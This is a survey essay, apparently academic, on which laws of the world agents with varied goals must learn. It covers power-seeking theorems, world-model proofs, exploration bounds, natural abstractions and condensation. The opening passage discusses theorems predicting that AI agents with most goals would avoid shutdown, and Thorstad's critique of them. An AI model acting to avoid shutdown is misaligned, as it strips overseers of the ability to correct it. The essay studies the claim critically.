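Turner and colleagues concede that weighting all reshuffled goals equally is a choice, since some may be much more likely than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent acts on its own goal, so how it would act on most reshuffled goals is weak evidence of what it will do, unless it could easily have had one of those goals instead. He also separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about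 other people and the law. Even without a moral conflict, a law that is useful for most goals can go unlearned because each agent has a more valuable use for its limited capacity, as with the rain law when each specialist has room for only one law.

Thorstad's most damaging example concerns shutdown, which the theorems treat as a dead end that agents with most goals would avoid. He replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that agents with most goals would go there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value these states similarly because they are much alike. But the defender would then have to give up the assumption that every reshuffling of values is equally likely, on which the counting depends.

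The same objection applies to knowledge. If each arrangement of the pebbles on the garden path counts as a separate outcome, then learning how pebbles stay in place makes thousands of outcomes attainable. Under a symmetric distribution over goals, this knowledge would serve most goals better than the soil law and its three crops, though hardly any actual gardener would prefer it. Requiring one piece of knowledge to be better for every goal avoids the counting, but a single gardener who cares only about pebbles would keep the soil law from meeting that requirement. The answer under either standard depends on which outcomes one includes and how finely one divides them, much as the number of laws in Fodor's example depended on whether one counted fridgeons.

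## What success at many goals forces an agent to learn, and what it costs

The gardener who chose a law in winter knew that her employer would want either vegetables or fruit. Suppose instead that he might ask for almost anything, and that she succeeds at each request nearly as often as anyone could. She must then know a good deal about her garden. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out an approximately correct model of its environment from its choices. The paper presents this as a reply to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one.

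### Agents, goals and failure rates

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability, *P*ₛₛ′(*a*), and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities. Each entry is a law, since it predicts what follows from an action.

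The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require several of these subgoals in a fixed order, and can allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

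The agent chooses each action from the goal and the history so far, without randomness. It has a failure rate of δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works or how it learned.

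### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the gardener can sow a bare bed, which either sprouts or fails, and she can always clear the bed and sow again. An observer wants to find the probability of sprouting, which is 0.2. He gives her a goal with two alternatives. She can ring a bell and then sow 100 times and have the bed sprout at most *k* times, or blow a whistle and then sow 100 times and have it sprout more than *k* times. Her first action shows which alternative she is pursuing.

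The chance of at most 19 successes is 46%, and the chance of at most 20 is 56%. A gardener who always picks the likelier alternative therefore switches from the whistle to the bell at *k* = 20 as the observer raises *k* from zero, and the observer estimates the probability as 20/100. If her failure rate is 0.5, she might switch anywhere from 18 to 22, which gives an estimate between 0.18 and 0.22. The observer can fill in the whole table by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

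Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate *P̂* is at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt at sowing involves two subgoals, getting to the bed to sow it and obtaining a particular outcome, so 100 attempts plus the first action make a goal of depth 201. For a probability of 0.2 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at that depth is √(0.32/180), or about 0.042. At depth 801 it falls to 0.021. Greater depth can also make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same bound of 0.042 if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,801.

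Rare outcomes are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the probability, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or competence need only learn a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

They tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At a depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But these agents planned with explicit models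 learned from experience, so the experiment shows only that an observer can recover a model that is already there. Tests on trained networks are needed to find out whether other kinds of agent acquire one.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The bound gives no guarantee for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal at every goal about the state right after its next action without revealing any transition probability. It only has to know which action is most likely to lead to each set of states. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of any one probability.

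A short-sighted agent may still need to know some laws, because in most environments actions have different effects. A gardener who cares only about tomorrow may have to know that watering makes a bed more likely to sprout, though she doesn't have to know how likely. Deeper goals make the probabilities matter because repetition magnifies small differences. Sprouting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25 are close for a single sowing, but they lead to very different chances of more than 22 successes in 100 sowings.

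### Changes in the environment

An earlier theorem keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment instead. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret across a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, and an exact one if the agent is optimal. A causal model describes which variables influence which, so it can predict what happens if someone changes one of them.

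The method is again to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the soil is acid with a probability of 0.2, and the gardener must decide whether to add lime without testing it. The right decision earns the same payoff whether the soil is acid or not. An observer tells her that, with probability *q*, someone has made the soil acid, and that otherwise nobody has touched it. The chance of acid soil is now *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which reaches one half at *q* = 0.375. If the observer sees her start to add lime when *q* reaches 0.375, he can solve for the original 0.2.

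Other shifts reveal the direction of cause and effect. If acid soil turns leaves yellow, leaf colour is normally a good guide to acidity. But if someone dyes the leaves yellow, a gardener who knows that the soil affects the leaves, and not the reverse, will stop relying on their colour. A gardener who knows only that the two go together may add lime for no reason.

The theorem makes some strong assumptions. The agent's decision affects its payoff but no other variables, and the agent is told about each shift, so it never has to detect one itself. The causal model also covers only variables that influence the payoff, directly or through other variables. Insects don't influence the vegetable grower's payoff, so she can ignore them however many shifts she has to cope with. But she can no longer ignore a normally steady variable that influences her crop, such as the water table, once it might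 change.

Richens and Everitt point out that the causal model can be used to find good policies for any goal that depends on its variables. An agent with a single goal may therefore acquire knowledge that serves many other goals.

Coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. The 2025 paper gives the example of a state with two variables, one of which causes the other. A table of transition probabilities can predict both variables from the previous state and the action, which is enough to plan for any goal. But almost any such table is compatible with either direction of causation, so an agent can succeed at every goal without knowing which variable is the cause.

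### When the goals cover only part of the environment

The 2025 theorem leaves the problem of relevance unsolved. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent has to know every transition that isn't too rare, but this follows from the choice of goals. For every transition, the set includes goals that require it to occur a certain number of times. If the position of each pebble on the garden path is part of the state, the gardener must know how pebbles move because some of her goals are about pebbles.

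The proof recovers one transition probability at a time, using only goals about that transition. If the gardener succeeds at the goals about sowing and fails at all others, the observer can still recover the probability of sprouting, but the theorem guarantees nothing else. The gardener doesn't need to know her way around the garden, because the goals have no deadline and she can wander at random until she returns to the bed.

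Consider again the plot where rain, acid soil and insects can each be present or absent, for which a complete model contains 112 probabilities. Suppose all the vegetable grower's goals concern rain and soil, and insects influence neither. States that differ only in insects then behave alike for her purposes, so she can merge them. This leaves four states and two actions, with three independent probabilities for each combination, or 24 in all. (The 48 numbers in the earlier count, for value-equivalent models, included each of these twice, once with insects and once without.)

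If the merged environment meets the theorem's conditions, a gardener who succeeds at every goal about rain and soil must approximately know those 24 probabilities. She can succeed without knowing anything about insects, because tracking them would not improve her chances. But if insects changed the soil, she could not merge the states this way and would generally have to track insects too. An agent therefore has to learn about the features its goals mention and whatever influences those features.

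The same reasoning applies to a fruit grower whose goals concern rain and insects. Both gardeners must know how rain behaves, but neither needs a full model of the plot. Specialists who succeed at their goals can thus share knowledge simply because those goals depend on some of the same features.

The theorem implies that if an agent is too small to hold the required model, its failure rate must exceed δ for some goal, but it does not determine which one. Predicting that still requires knowing what each law is worth to the agent. The two specialists with room for one law each leave out the rain law, even though both would need it to succeed at everything they might want.

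### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

To express a goal such as "exactly 20 successes in 100 attempts" as a list of alternatives, one has to list every order in which the successes could occur, which makes more than 5 × 10²⁰ series. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

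Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of sprouting is 0.2, an optimal gardener prefers seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) to a single success, but prefers a single success to eight failures in a row (a 17% chance). From these two choices, an observer can work out that the probability lies between about 0.188 and 0.203, using goals of depth 17 or less. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiments. For a fixed failure rate below one half, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

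Cifuentes also extends the original method to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must again be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The bound is also weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For a probability of 0.2, a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 attempts, it is about 0.066 instead of 0.042.

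Richens and colleagues listed the assumption of full observation as a limitation of their proof. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds if the agent cannot fully observe the state, even if all states look the same to it. This is surprising because such an agent never finds out where it is or whether it has achieved its goal. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can do no better than move at random, so its only real decision is which of the two alternatives is more likely.

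The theorem fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, when all states look alike, an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing any of the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases, and suggests that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem fail.

These extensions help to show what sort of competence the theorem assumes. Its goals are much like bets on how often something will happen, so it isn't surprising that an agent that wins them knows the odds. A gardener could be excellent at growing every crop anyone wants and still do badly at "blow the whistle and then get more than 20 successes in 100", in which case the theorem would not apply to her. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of simple tasks would lead to the same conclusion, and they propose searching for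 them in future work. Until someone finds a set that resembles what people ask of agents, the theorem is stronger evidence about an ideal of generality than about any particular capable agent.

Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. This is still a stronger result than the Good Regulator theorem, under which an agent that responded to every state in the same way could count as a model.

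### The price of being ready for any goal

The number of observations an agent needs to learn such a model depends on the range of goals it prepares for. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores an environment before it has any reward function. It then receives reward functions and has to find a good policy for each without further observations. A policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

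With *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, their method needs at most about *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small. They prove that every method needs at least about *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² episodes in the worst case. If the agent knows its reward function from the start, about *H*²*SA*/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for any goal multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly the number of states.

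Hoeffding's inequality roughly explains the extra factor. For a single goal, the agent has to estimate how good the next state will be on average for each state and action. For *M* goals, it has to estimate *M* such averages from the same observations, and the number of observations it needs grows with ln *M*. If a goal can label each of the *S* possible next states as good or bad, there are 2ˢ goals, and the natural logarithm of 2ˢ is about 0.69*S*.

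Jin and colleagues' agent first learns how to reach each state by pretending there is a reward for being there. It then picks at random among the policies it has learned and records what happens. It does not have to visit states that no policy is likely to reach. In one of their examples, even the best policy reaches a certain state only once in a million episodes. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, such a state hardly affects how much reward the agent can get under any reward function. An agent can therefore prepare for every goal without learning every law of its environment.

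Most agents will face only a limited number of goals. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers an agent that explores without a reward and then has to perform well at *N* tasks. The method favours actions the agent has tried less often, or that lead to parts of the environment it has explored less. It needs at most about *H*⁵*SA* log *N*/ε² episodes, and Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of about *H*²*SA* log *N*/ε². Their agent sees only samples of each task's rewards, at the states it has visited, whereas Jin and colleagues' agent receives complete reward functions. Because Zhang and colleagues' agent also has to estimate the rewards, the number of episodes it needs grows without limit as tasks are added.

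For 100 states and 10 tasks, ignoring constants, the horizon *H* and the common factor *A*/ε², the figures are as follows.

| What the agent prepares for | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, known from the start | *S* = 100 | *S* = 100 |
| Ten tasks, revealed after exploration | *S* ln *N* ≈ 230 | *S* ln *N* ≈ 230 |
| Any goal, revealed after exploration | *S*² = 10,000 | *S*² = 10,000 |

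By this measure, preparing for any possible goal takes about 43 times as much exploration as preparing for ten tasks. Exploring separately for each of the ten tasks would total 1,000, more than four times as much as exploring once for all of them.

The 2020 bounds alone do not prove that preparing for ten tasks takes fewer episodes than preparing for any goal, because they depend differently on the horizon. If each episode has 10 steps, the upper bound for ten tasks is 230 × 10⁵, or 23 million, while the lower bound for any goal is 10,000 × 10², or 1 million. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) largely settles the question. When the possible reward functions are not too numerous, its method needs about *H*³*SA*/ε² episodes for small ε, up to logarithmic factors. For arbitrary rewards, it proves a lower bound of about *H*³*S*²*A*/ε². Both expressions contain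 *H*³, so for small ε, preparing for arbitrary rewards does require more episodes, by a factor of about *S*.

To be ready for any goal, an agent also needs more than a good estimate of each transition. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, each with probability 0.01. A table that gives 0.02 to half of them and zero to the rest is wrong by only 0.01 in each entry. But if the goal is to reach any state in the first half, the table predicts certain success when the true chance is 50%. At depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, Richens and colleagues' bound allows an error of about 0.0105 in each entry, so it would not rule out this table. Zhang and colleagues prove that the data from their method yield accurate estimates of individual transitions, except from states that are hard to reach, and that the amount of data needed grows only linearly with the number of states.

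The number of states grows quickly with the number of features. A garden with 20 features, each present or absent, has about a million states. The figure for ten tasks is then about 2.4 million, and the figure for any goal is about 1.1 trillion. All these bounds assume that learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. If the 20 features change independently, a complete model needs only two probabilities per feature for each action, or 80 for an agent with two actions.

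## What makes some regularities useful for almost any goal

Counting goals does not show whether the gardener has more use for the laws of soil or the laws of pebbles, because the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Several theorists have looked for an answer in the structure of the world instead. They disagree about what makes a regularity useful to agents with very different goals, and about whether that usefulness comes from the world or from the learner.

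### Effects that reach far

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. But to predict how far the air will push a piston, an agent needs only a few numbers, such as its pressure, temperature and volume. The positions and velocities of individual molecules make no lasting difference to anything far away, because collisions quickly scramble that information.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from cases like this. It says that the effects of most systems on distant things depend only on a small summary of the system, and that many different kinds of agent learn to use the same summaries. Wentworth separates these two claims in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He thinks abstraction is mostly a matter of how the world is structured, and he treats it as a further, nontrivial claim that selection makes the inside of an agent reflect this structure.

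The claim about the world would explain why some laws serve many goals. Suppose an agent cares about a gas only because of its effects on distant things, and those effects depend only on the gas's pressure, temperature and volume. An agent that knows these numbers would then gain nothing from further details about the molecules. Laws that relate pressure to temperature can help with any such goal, while laws about single molecules help with none. Likewise, a pebble on the garden path affects little beyond the path, so the laws of pebbles matter mainly to someone who cares about pebbles for their own sake. Such a person could exist, but the claim gives a reason to treat her goal as a special case without relying on a count of outcomes.

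Supporters of the hypothesis accept that an agent may not use every natural abstraction. People on an equatorial island, for example, may never need the idea of snow. But supporters claim that there are no two slightly different natural ideas of snow, so anyone who has the idea has the same one. They also accept that what counts as natural depends on what else exists. A tree's DNA sequence predicts a great deal in a world full of related trees, but if that tree were all that remained of the Earth, most of the sequence would predict nothing about anything far away.

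### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into two conditions. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two separate parts of a gas. A latent variable Λ is natural if

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon,\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

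The equation on the left is the mediation condition. Once the agent knows Λ, neither observation helps it predict the other, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. The inequalities on the right are the redundancy condition. *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*₁, and ε is a small tolerance, so either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because every part of the gas has the same temperature and the parts otherwise vary independently. A less technical post, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the example of the general properties of dogs, as opposed to the details of any one dog.

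For example, a bag might hold equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it in two batches of ten. Before the first toss, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind it is. A single toss would reduce that to 0.47 bits, and a batch of ten reduces it to about 0.003. The kind of coin is therefore close to a natural latent between the two batches, but not between two single tosses.

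| Candidate latent | Accounts for what the batches share? | Can be worked out from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | Yes | Yes, to within 0.003 bits |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes | No, the second batch leaves 4.7 bits unknown |
| A constant | No | Yes |

A law can take the place of the coin. Suppose the same kind of weather follows dark clouds 90% of the time, but the gardener doesn't know whether it is rain or dry weather. Each day with dark clouds is like a toss, and the form of the law, meaning which kind of weather usually follows, is a natural latent between any ten such days and any ten others. The weather on one particular day is not a natural latent, because the records of other days do not reveal it. In this example, separate stretches of experience share the law but not the states.

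Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the two batches but may explain them with different latents. Any latent Bob uses must account for everything the batches share. If he knew his latent's value but was still unsure of the kind of coin, seeing the first batch would tell him the kind and improve his predictions of the second, so his latent would not account for everything they share. Bob's latent must therefore determine the kind of coin. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about the kind of coin is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.005 bits here. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two agents can translate between them.

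No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the full record of either batch as his latent, since each accounts for what the batches share. So Alice's latent has to be a function of each record on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also covers summaries that the observations reveal less reliably. In one example, the coin may have any bias, each batch has 1,000 tosses, and the summary is whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so any latent that accounts for what the batches share must leave at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

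Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose clouds predict rain correctly 90% of the time. A single day's clouds and rain then share some information, but nothing informative can be worked out reliably both from the clouds alone and from the rain alone. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of one observation always equals some function of the other, and the observations are independent once that value is known.

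The theorem also assumes that the agents already predict the same observations equally well and can explain all the connections between those observations, but bounded agents may do neither. For example, the two specialists, who each have room for one law, disagree about how well leaves predict soil. Computation matters too, since an encrypted record of the tosses determines the kind of coin but is useless to someone without the key.

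Wentworth and Lorell give only intuitive arguments for convergence among many minds, which they note was not their main question. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the observations share, so a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel will tend to use it. For example, someone who can pass on only one bit about the first batch should report which side came up more often. A system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails will also tend to track natural latents, because it can recover them from the other inputs. Both arguments seem reasonable for agents that need to predict the observations, but they give no reason for an agent to care about those observations.

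### Answering many questions from few variables

Information theory measures how much an agent's knowledge preserves about the world, but *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) points out that it leaves open how the knowledge is organised. The shortest record is often badly organised. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy and a quarter are rainy. A weather diary can then use 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, so that each day has its own digits. But if the three are equally common, Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance*, the shortest code has to combine several days in the same digits. Someone looking up one day then has to decode others as well.

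Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is about organising knowledge so that each of many questions can be answered by consulting only a few variables. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to running an information desk with a library of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. If two subjects both use differential equations, the equations should have their own notebook, so that the clerk never fetches the same material twice.

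For a set of questions *Q*, the cost is the amount of information the clerk has to fetch:

$$\text{cost}(Q)=\sum_{A\,\cap\,Q\neq\varnothing}H\big(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_{\text{above }A}\big)\ \ge\ H(\text{answers to }Q)$$

Here Λ_A is the notebook tagged with the questions in *A*, and the notebooks above it have all of its tags and more. The clerk always fetches these along with Λ_A, so Λ_A need not repeat their contents. The cost can never be lower than the information in the answers. Condensation is perfect if the cost equals that information for every set of questions.

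*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin decides whether their topic is animals or tools, and each word is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic is one bit and the choice of each word is another, for a total of four bits. The table shows how many bits it takes to look up the words.

| Filing system | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
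|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored separately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last system is perfect. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect systems for the same questions correspond to each other. Together, the contents of a notebook and all those above it determine the contents of the matching notebooks in the other system, and vice versa. *A Summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case in which one notebook holds everything the observations share. It also explains that perfection is demanding, because each answer on its own must determine the contents of every notebook the clerk needs for it.

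In this theory, a law is widely useful if its notebook has many tags. When condensation is perfect, no other system does better on any set of questions, so it makes no difference how often visitors ask each one, and visitors with different interests would all want the same library.

Perfect condensation is not always possible, however. Suppose again that it rains exactly when one of two signs is present without the other, and that visitors may ask about either sign or about the rain. Any two of the answers are independent, so they share no information. With three separate notebooks, a visitor reads one bit to answer one question but three bits to answer all three, even though the answers contain only two bits of information. With a single two-bit notebook, a visitor reads two bits whether they ask one question or all three. The better library depends on what visitors usually ask, and agents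 with different goals have no reason to choose the same one.

Milder failures occur when a system has structure at every scale. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers a random walk, which moves one step up or down at each moment. One agent might summarise the walk by its height at the halfway point, then at a point within each half, and so on. Another might choose slightly different points. Their variables do not match one to one, but a few of one agent's variables roughly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat expects similar difficulties with visual scenes, where seeing a tree's branches helps to show its shape. He is looking for weaker conditions that would still imply some agreement in these cases.

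Demski adds that condensation doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that it is hard to justify the rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. For the problem of relevance, the main limitation is that someone has to supply the list of questions, and if enough of them are about pebbles, the laws of pebbles will have many tags.

### Whether agents should favour what is physically large

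Another proposal is that agents should look for energy instead of information. An agent that learns from videos of cubes sliding and colliding can describe each cube's position, orientation and motion with 12 numbers. A model that captures as much information as possible also has to describe scratches on the cubes and the changing light on their surfaces, which may take far more numbers. But a scratch displaces only a tiny fraction of the cube's mass, and the light carries little energy. An agent that favoured features with a lot of mass or energy would learn how the cubes move and leave out the scratches.

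The theory of natural latents does not automatically exclude incidental details, such as a scratch on a cube. If the two observations are frames of a video of the cube, a scratch visible in both can be worked out from either, so a natural latent between the frames has to include it. If the observations are instead the cube and a distant tower of blocks that it has knocked over, the cube's mass and speed matter but the scratch does not. Whether a feature counts as natural therefore depends on how one divides the world into observations.

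One objection to the energy proposal is that most energy is useless to an agent. The oceans contain a vast amount of heat, but hardly any of it can do work, and living things look for the small share of energy that can. Another objection is that agents learn what matters by acting. A child who stacks cubes and knocks them down soon learns more about their motion than about their scratches. A defender of the proposal answered that actions also cause lasting, visible scratches, so an agent that predicts the results of its actions still has to predict the scratches. The defender also conceded that nobody knows how to make a neural network model the energy in a scene from pictures alone. People have an advantage because they can feel forces through their muscles.

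The proposal is too simple as a rule about relevance. A frost warning on the radio reaches the gardener with almost no energy, and it may save her whole crop. But the cubes example and the rainy garden forecasts both show a weakness in any theory that ranks features by the number of bits they carry.

### Working backwards from effects to causes

*Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, by Thane Ruthenis, starts from how agents use their knowledge. An agent interprets an observation by reasoning backwards to its cause, and then to the cause of that. It plans by reasoning backwards from the result it wants to what would bring it about, until it reaches an action it can take. Ruthenis therefore pictures the ideal agent as a mirror that reflects the past on one side and the future on the other.

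An agent has limited capacity, so it must compress its observations into a world model. Its influence is also limited, which forces it to compress the future it wants into a plan. On this view, a law is widely useful if it connects actions to many different results. Ruthenis gives the example of acquiring resources, which is a good first step in almost any plan. But the agent can only learn what counts as a resource by working backwards from many goals in its own environment. A gardener discovers that water is a resource because both beans and plums depend on it.

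An agent smaller than its world can mirror it only approximately. Ruthenis leaves it to research on natural abstractions to explain how the approximation works, and so doesn't explain which laws of its world the agent learns.

In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that some errors in a world model matter more than others. Ruthenis agreed that this depends on the agent's goals, since forgetting one digit of an acquaintance's phone number does less harm than forgetting one letter of the password that protects all one's others. Another reader pointed out that some processes are much harder to run backwards than forwards, as ciphers are meant to be. Animals seem to manage by avoiding situations where they would need to reverse one. This suggests that an agent should favour laws it can use in reverse. Finzi and colleagues showed in experiments with cellular automata that an agent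 can use some laws to predict effects but not in reverse.

### Laws of nature as summaries for limited creatures

Philosophers of science have reached similar ideas by asking what distinguishes a law of nature from a regularity that just happens to hold. David Lewis answered that the laws are the regularities in whichever summary of everything that ever happens best combines simplicity with informativeness. A being that could remember every event would not need such a summary. Several philosophers have therefore revised Lewis's account so that the best summary is the one most useful to creatures with limited knowledge and powers of calculation.

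For Chris Dorst, the laws are the regularities that most help limited creatures make predictions. Michael Hicks emphasises that people discover laws by experimenting on small, isolated systems and then need to apply them elsewhere. Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew argue that scientists look for laws that also cover situations that never occur because laws have to organise information in a way that limited creatures can use. Such creatures do not know in advance which situations they will meet, so they need laws that work in a wide range of them. The gardener who had to choose a law in winter faced a similar problem, though she was uncertain about her goal rather than her circumstances.

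An obvious objection is that this makes the laws of nature depend on us. If people had better memories, a different summary might suit them best, but it seems absurd that gravity would then no longer be a law. Lewis faced the same objection, because standards of simplicity might also depend on us. He hoped that one summary would be far ahead of its rivals by any reasonable standard. His hope resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis in that both are claims about the world that no definition can guarantee.

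The objection is weaker if a law is just a stable relation that supports predictions. Such relations hold whether or not anyone needs them, and an agent's limits affect only which ones are worth learning.

### Whether agreement comes from the world or from the learners

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that agents can share concepts that aren't natural in Wentworth's sense. It compares these shared concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which have very different ancestors but similar shapes because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same seas but look nothing like either animal, because squid have no backbone. Similar pressures can therefore lead to similar results, but only for creatures that are already alike in certain ways.

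According to the post, learners share some pressures because computation always takes resources. An apple described atom by atom has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as position and momentum, are enough for most purposes, so any learner with limited resources has reason to treat the apple as one object. Other similarities between learners are less universal. People deal mostly with things about a metre across that weigh about a kilogram and change over about a second, and an animal that relies on sonar may form different concepts from one that relies on sight. The post predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic and geometry, that they would probably also share our ideas of containers and paths if they lived at a similar scale, and that they would share our ideas of chairs and money only if they studied Earth.

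The two hypotheses predict different results when learners change. If the world alone supplied a concept, it should survive changes in the learner's design. Image classifiers usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster. The post cites an experiment in which classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions made mistakes that were more like people's, and concludes that the shared concepts depend partly on the classifier's design. Another critic of natural abstractions argues that current AI systems learn from photographs, text and code that people made at a human scale, so agreement among them may reflect that common source.

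One reader replied that the post never clearly explained how the two kinds of abstraction differ. The pressures to predict well and to save time and memory apply to practically every learner, so a concept that follows from these pressures alone is as natural as Wentworth's supporters need it to be. The reader accepted that a concept that requires further shared pressures would be a weaker result, and guessed that the human idea of goodness is such a concept. This example matters to the post's author, who worries that an AI system's idea of goodness might match ours in ordinary cases but diverge when the system pursues it very hard.

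A second dispute concerned similarity. Concepts group similar things, but similarity depends on how one measures it. Colours that are close when described by amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One reader argued that natural abstractions therefore require a naturally best set of measurements, whereas convergent abstractions require only that the learners happen to use similar ones. A supporter of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids the problem. If points come from two overlapping sources and someone stretches and bends the plot until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the points still refers to two sources.

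This reply works for learners with unlimited computation, but a reversible change of coordinates can hide information from a bounded learner, as encryption does. Learners of similar design may therefore agree on a concept that others cannot find, even though the structure behind it is real. For a bounded agent, the two hypotheses are then more compatible than the dispute suggests, because the world determines which summaries would work, and the agent can find only those within its limits.

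### What formal arguments can show about real agents

A formal argument can show that something is possible. The example of the gardeners, who agreed at one capacity and disagreed at the next, shows that agents with different goals can agree. A formal argument can also show that something is impossible, such as a perfect filing system for two signs and the rain. These conclusions hold for bacteria, people and machines if the assumptions hold for them.

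It is hard to know whether they do. Wentworth described on AXRP a case in which familiar assumptions failed. According to a well-known group of theorems, any trader that nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some fixed measure of success. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so he tried to work out what a market maximises. He then found a proof that even an ideal market may not maximise anything. A market that holds 150 shares each of Apple and Google might swap them one for one or two for one, depending on how earlier trades distributed wealth among its members. The theorems assume that preferences do not depend on history in this way. In such cases, Wentworth advises going back and correcting the theorem.

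Most of the theorems about which laws an agent should learn assume that the agent is optimal or nearly optimal. Real agents come from evolution or training, which usually work by small improvements and may never make a switch like the gardener's from the rain law to the soil law. Wentworth hopes for theorems that start from selection instead, but he thinks researchers still lack the right concepts for some of them, such as theorems about modularity, the division of an organism or a network into fairly separate parts.

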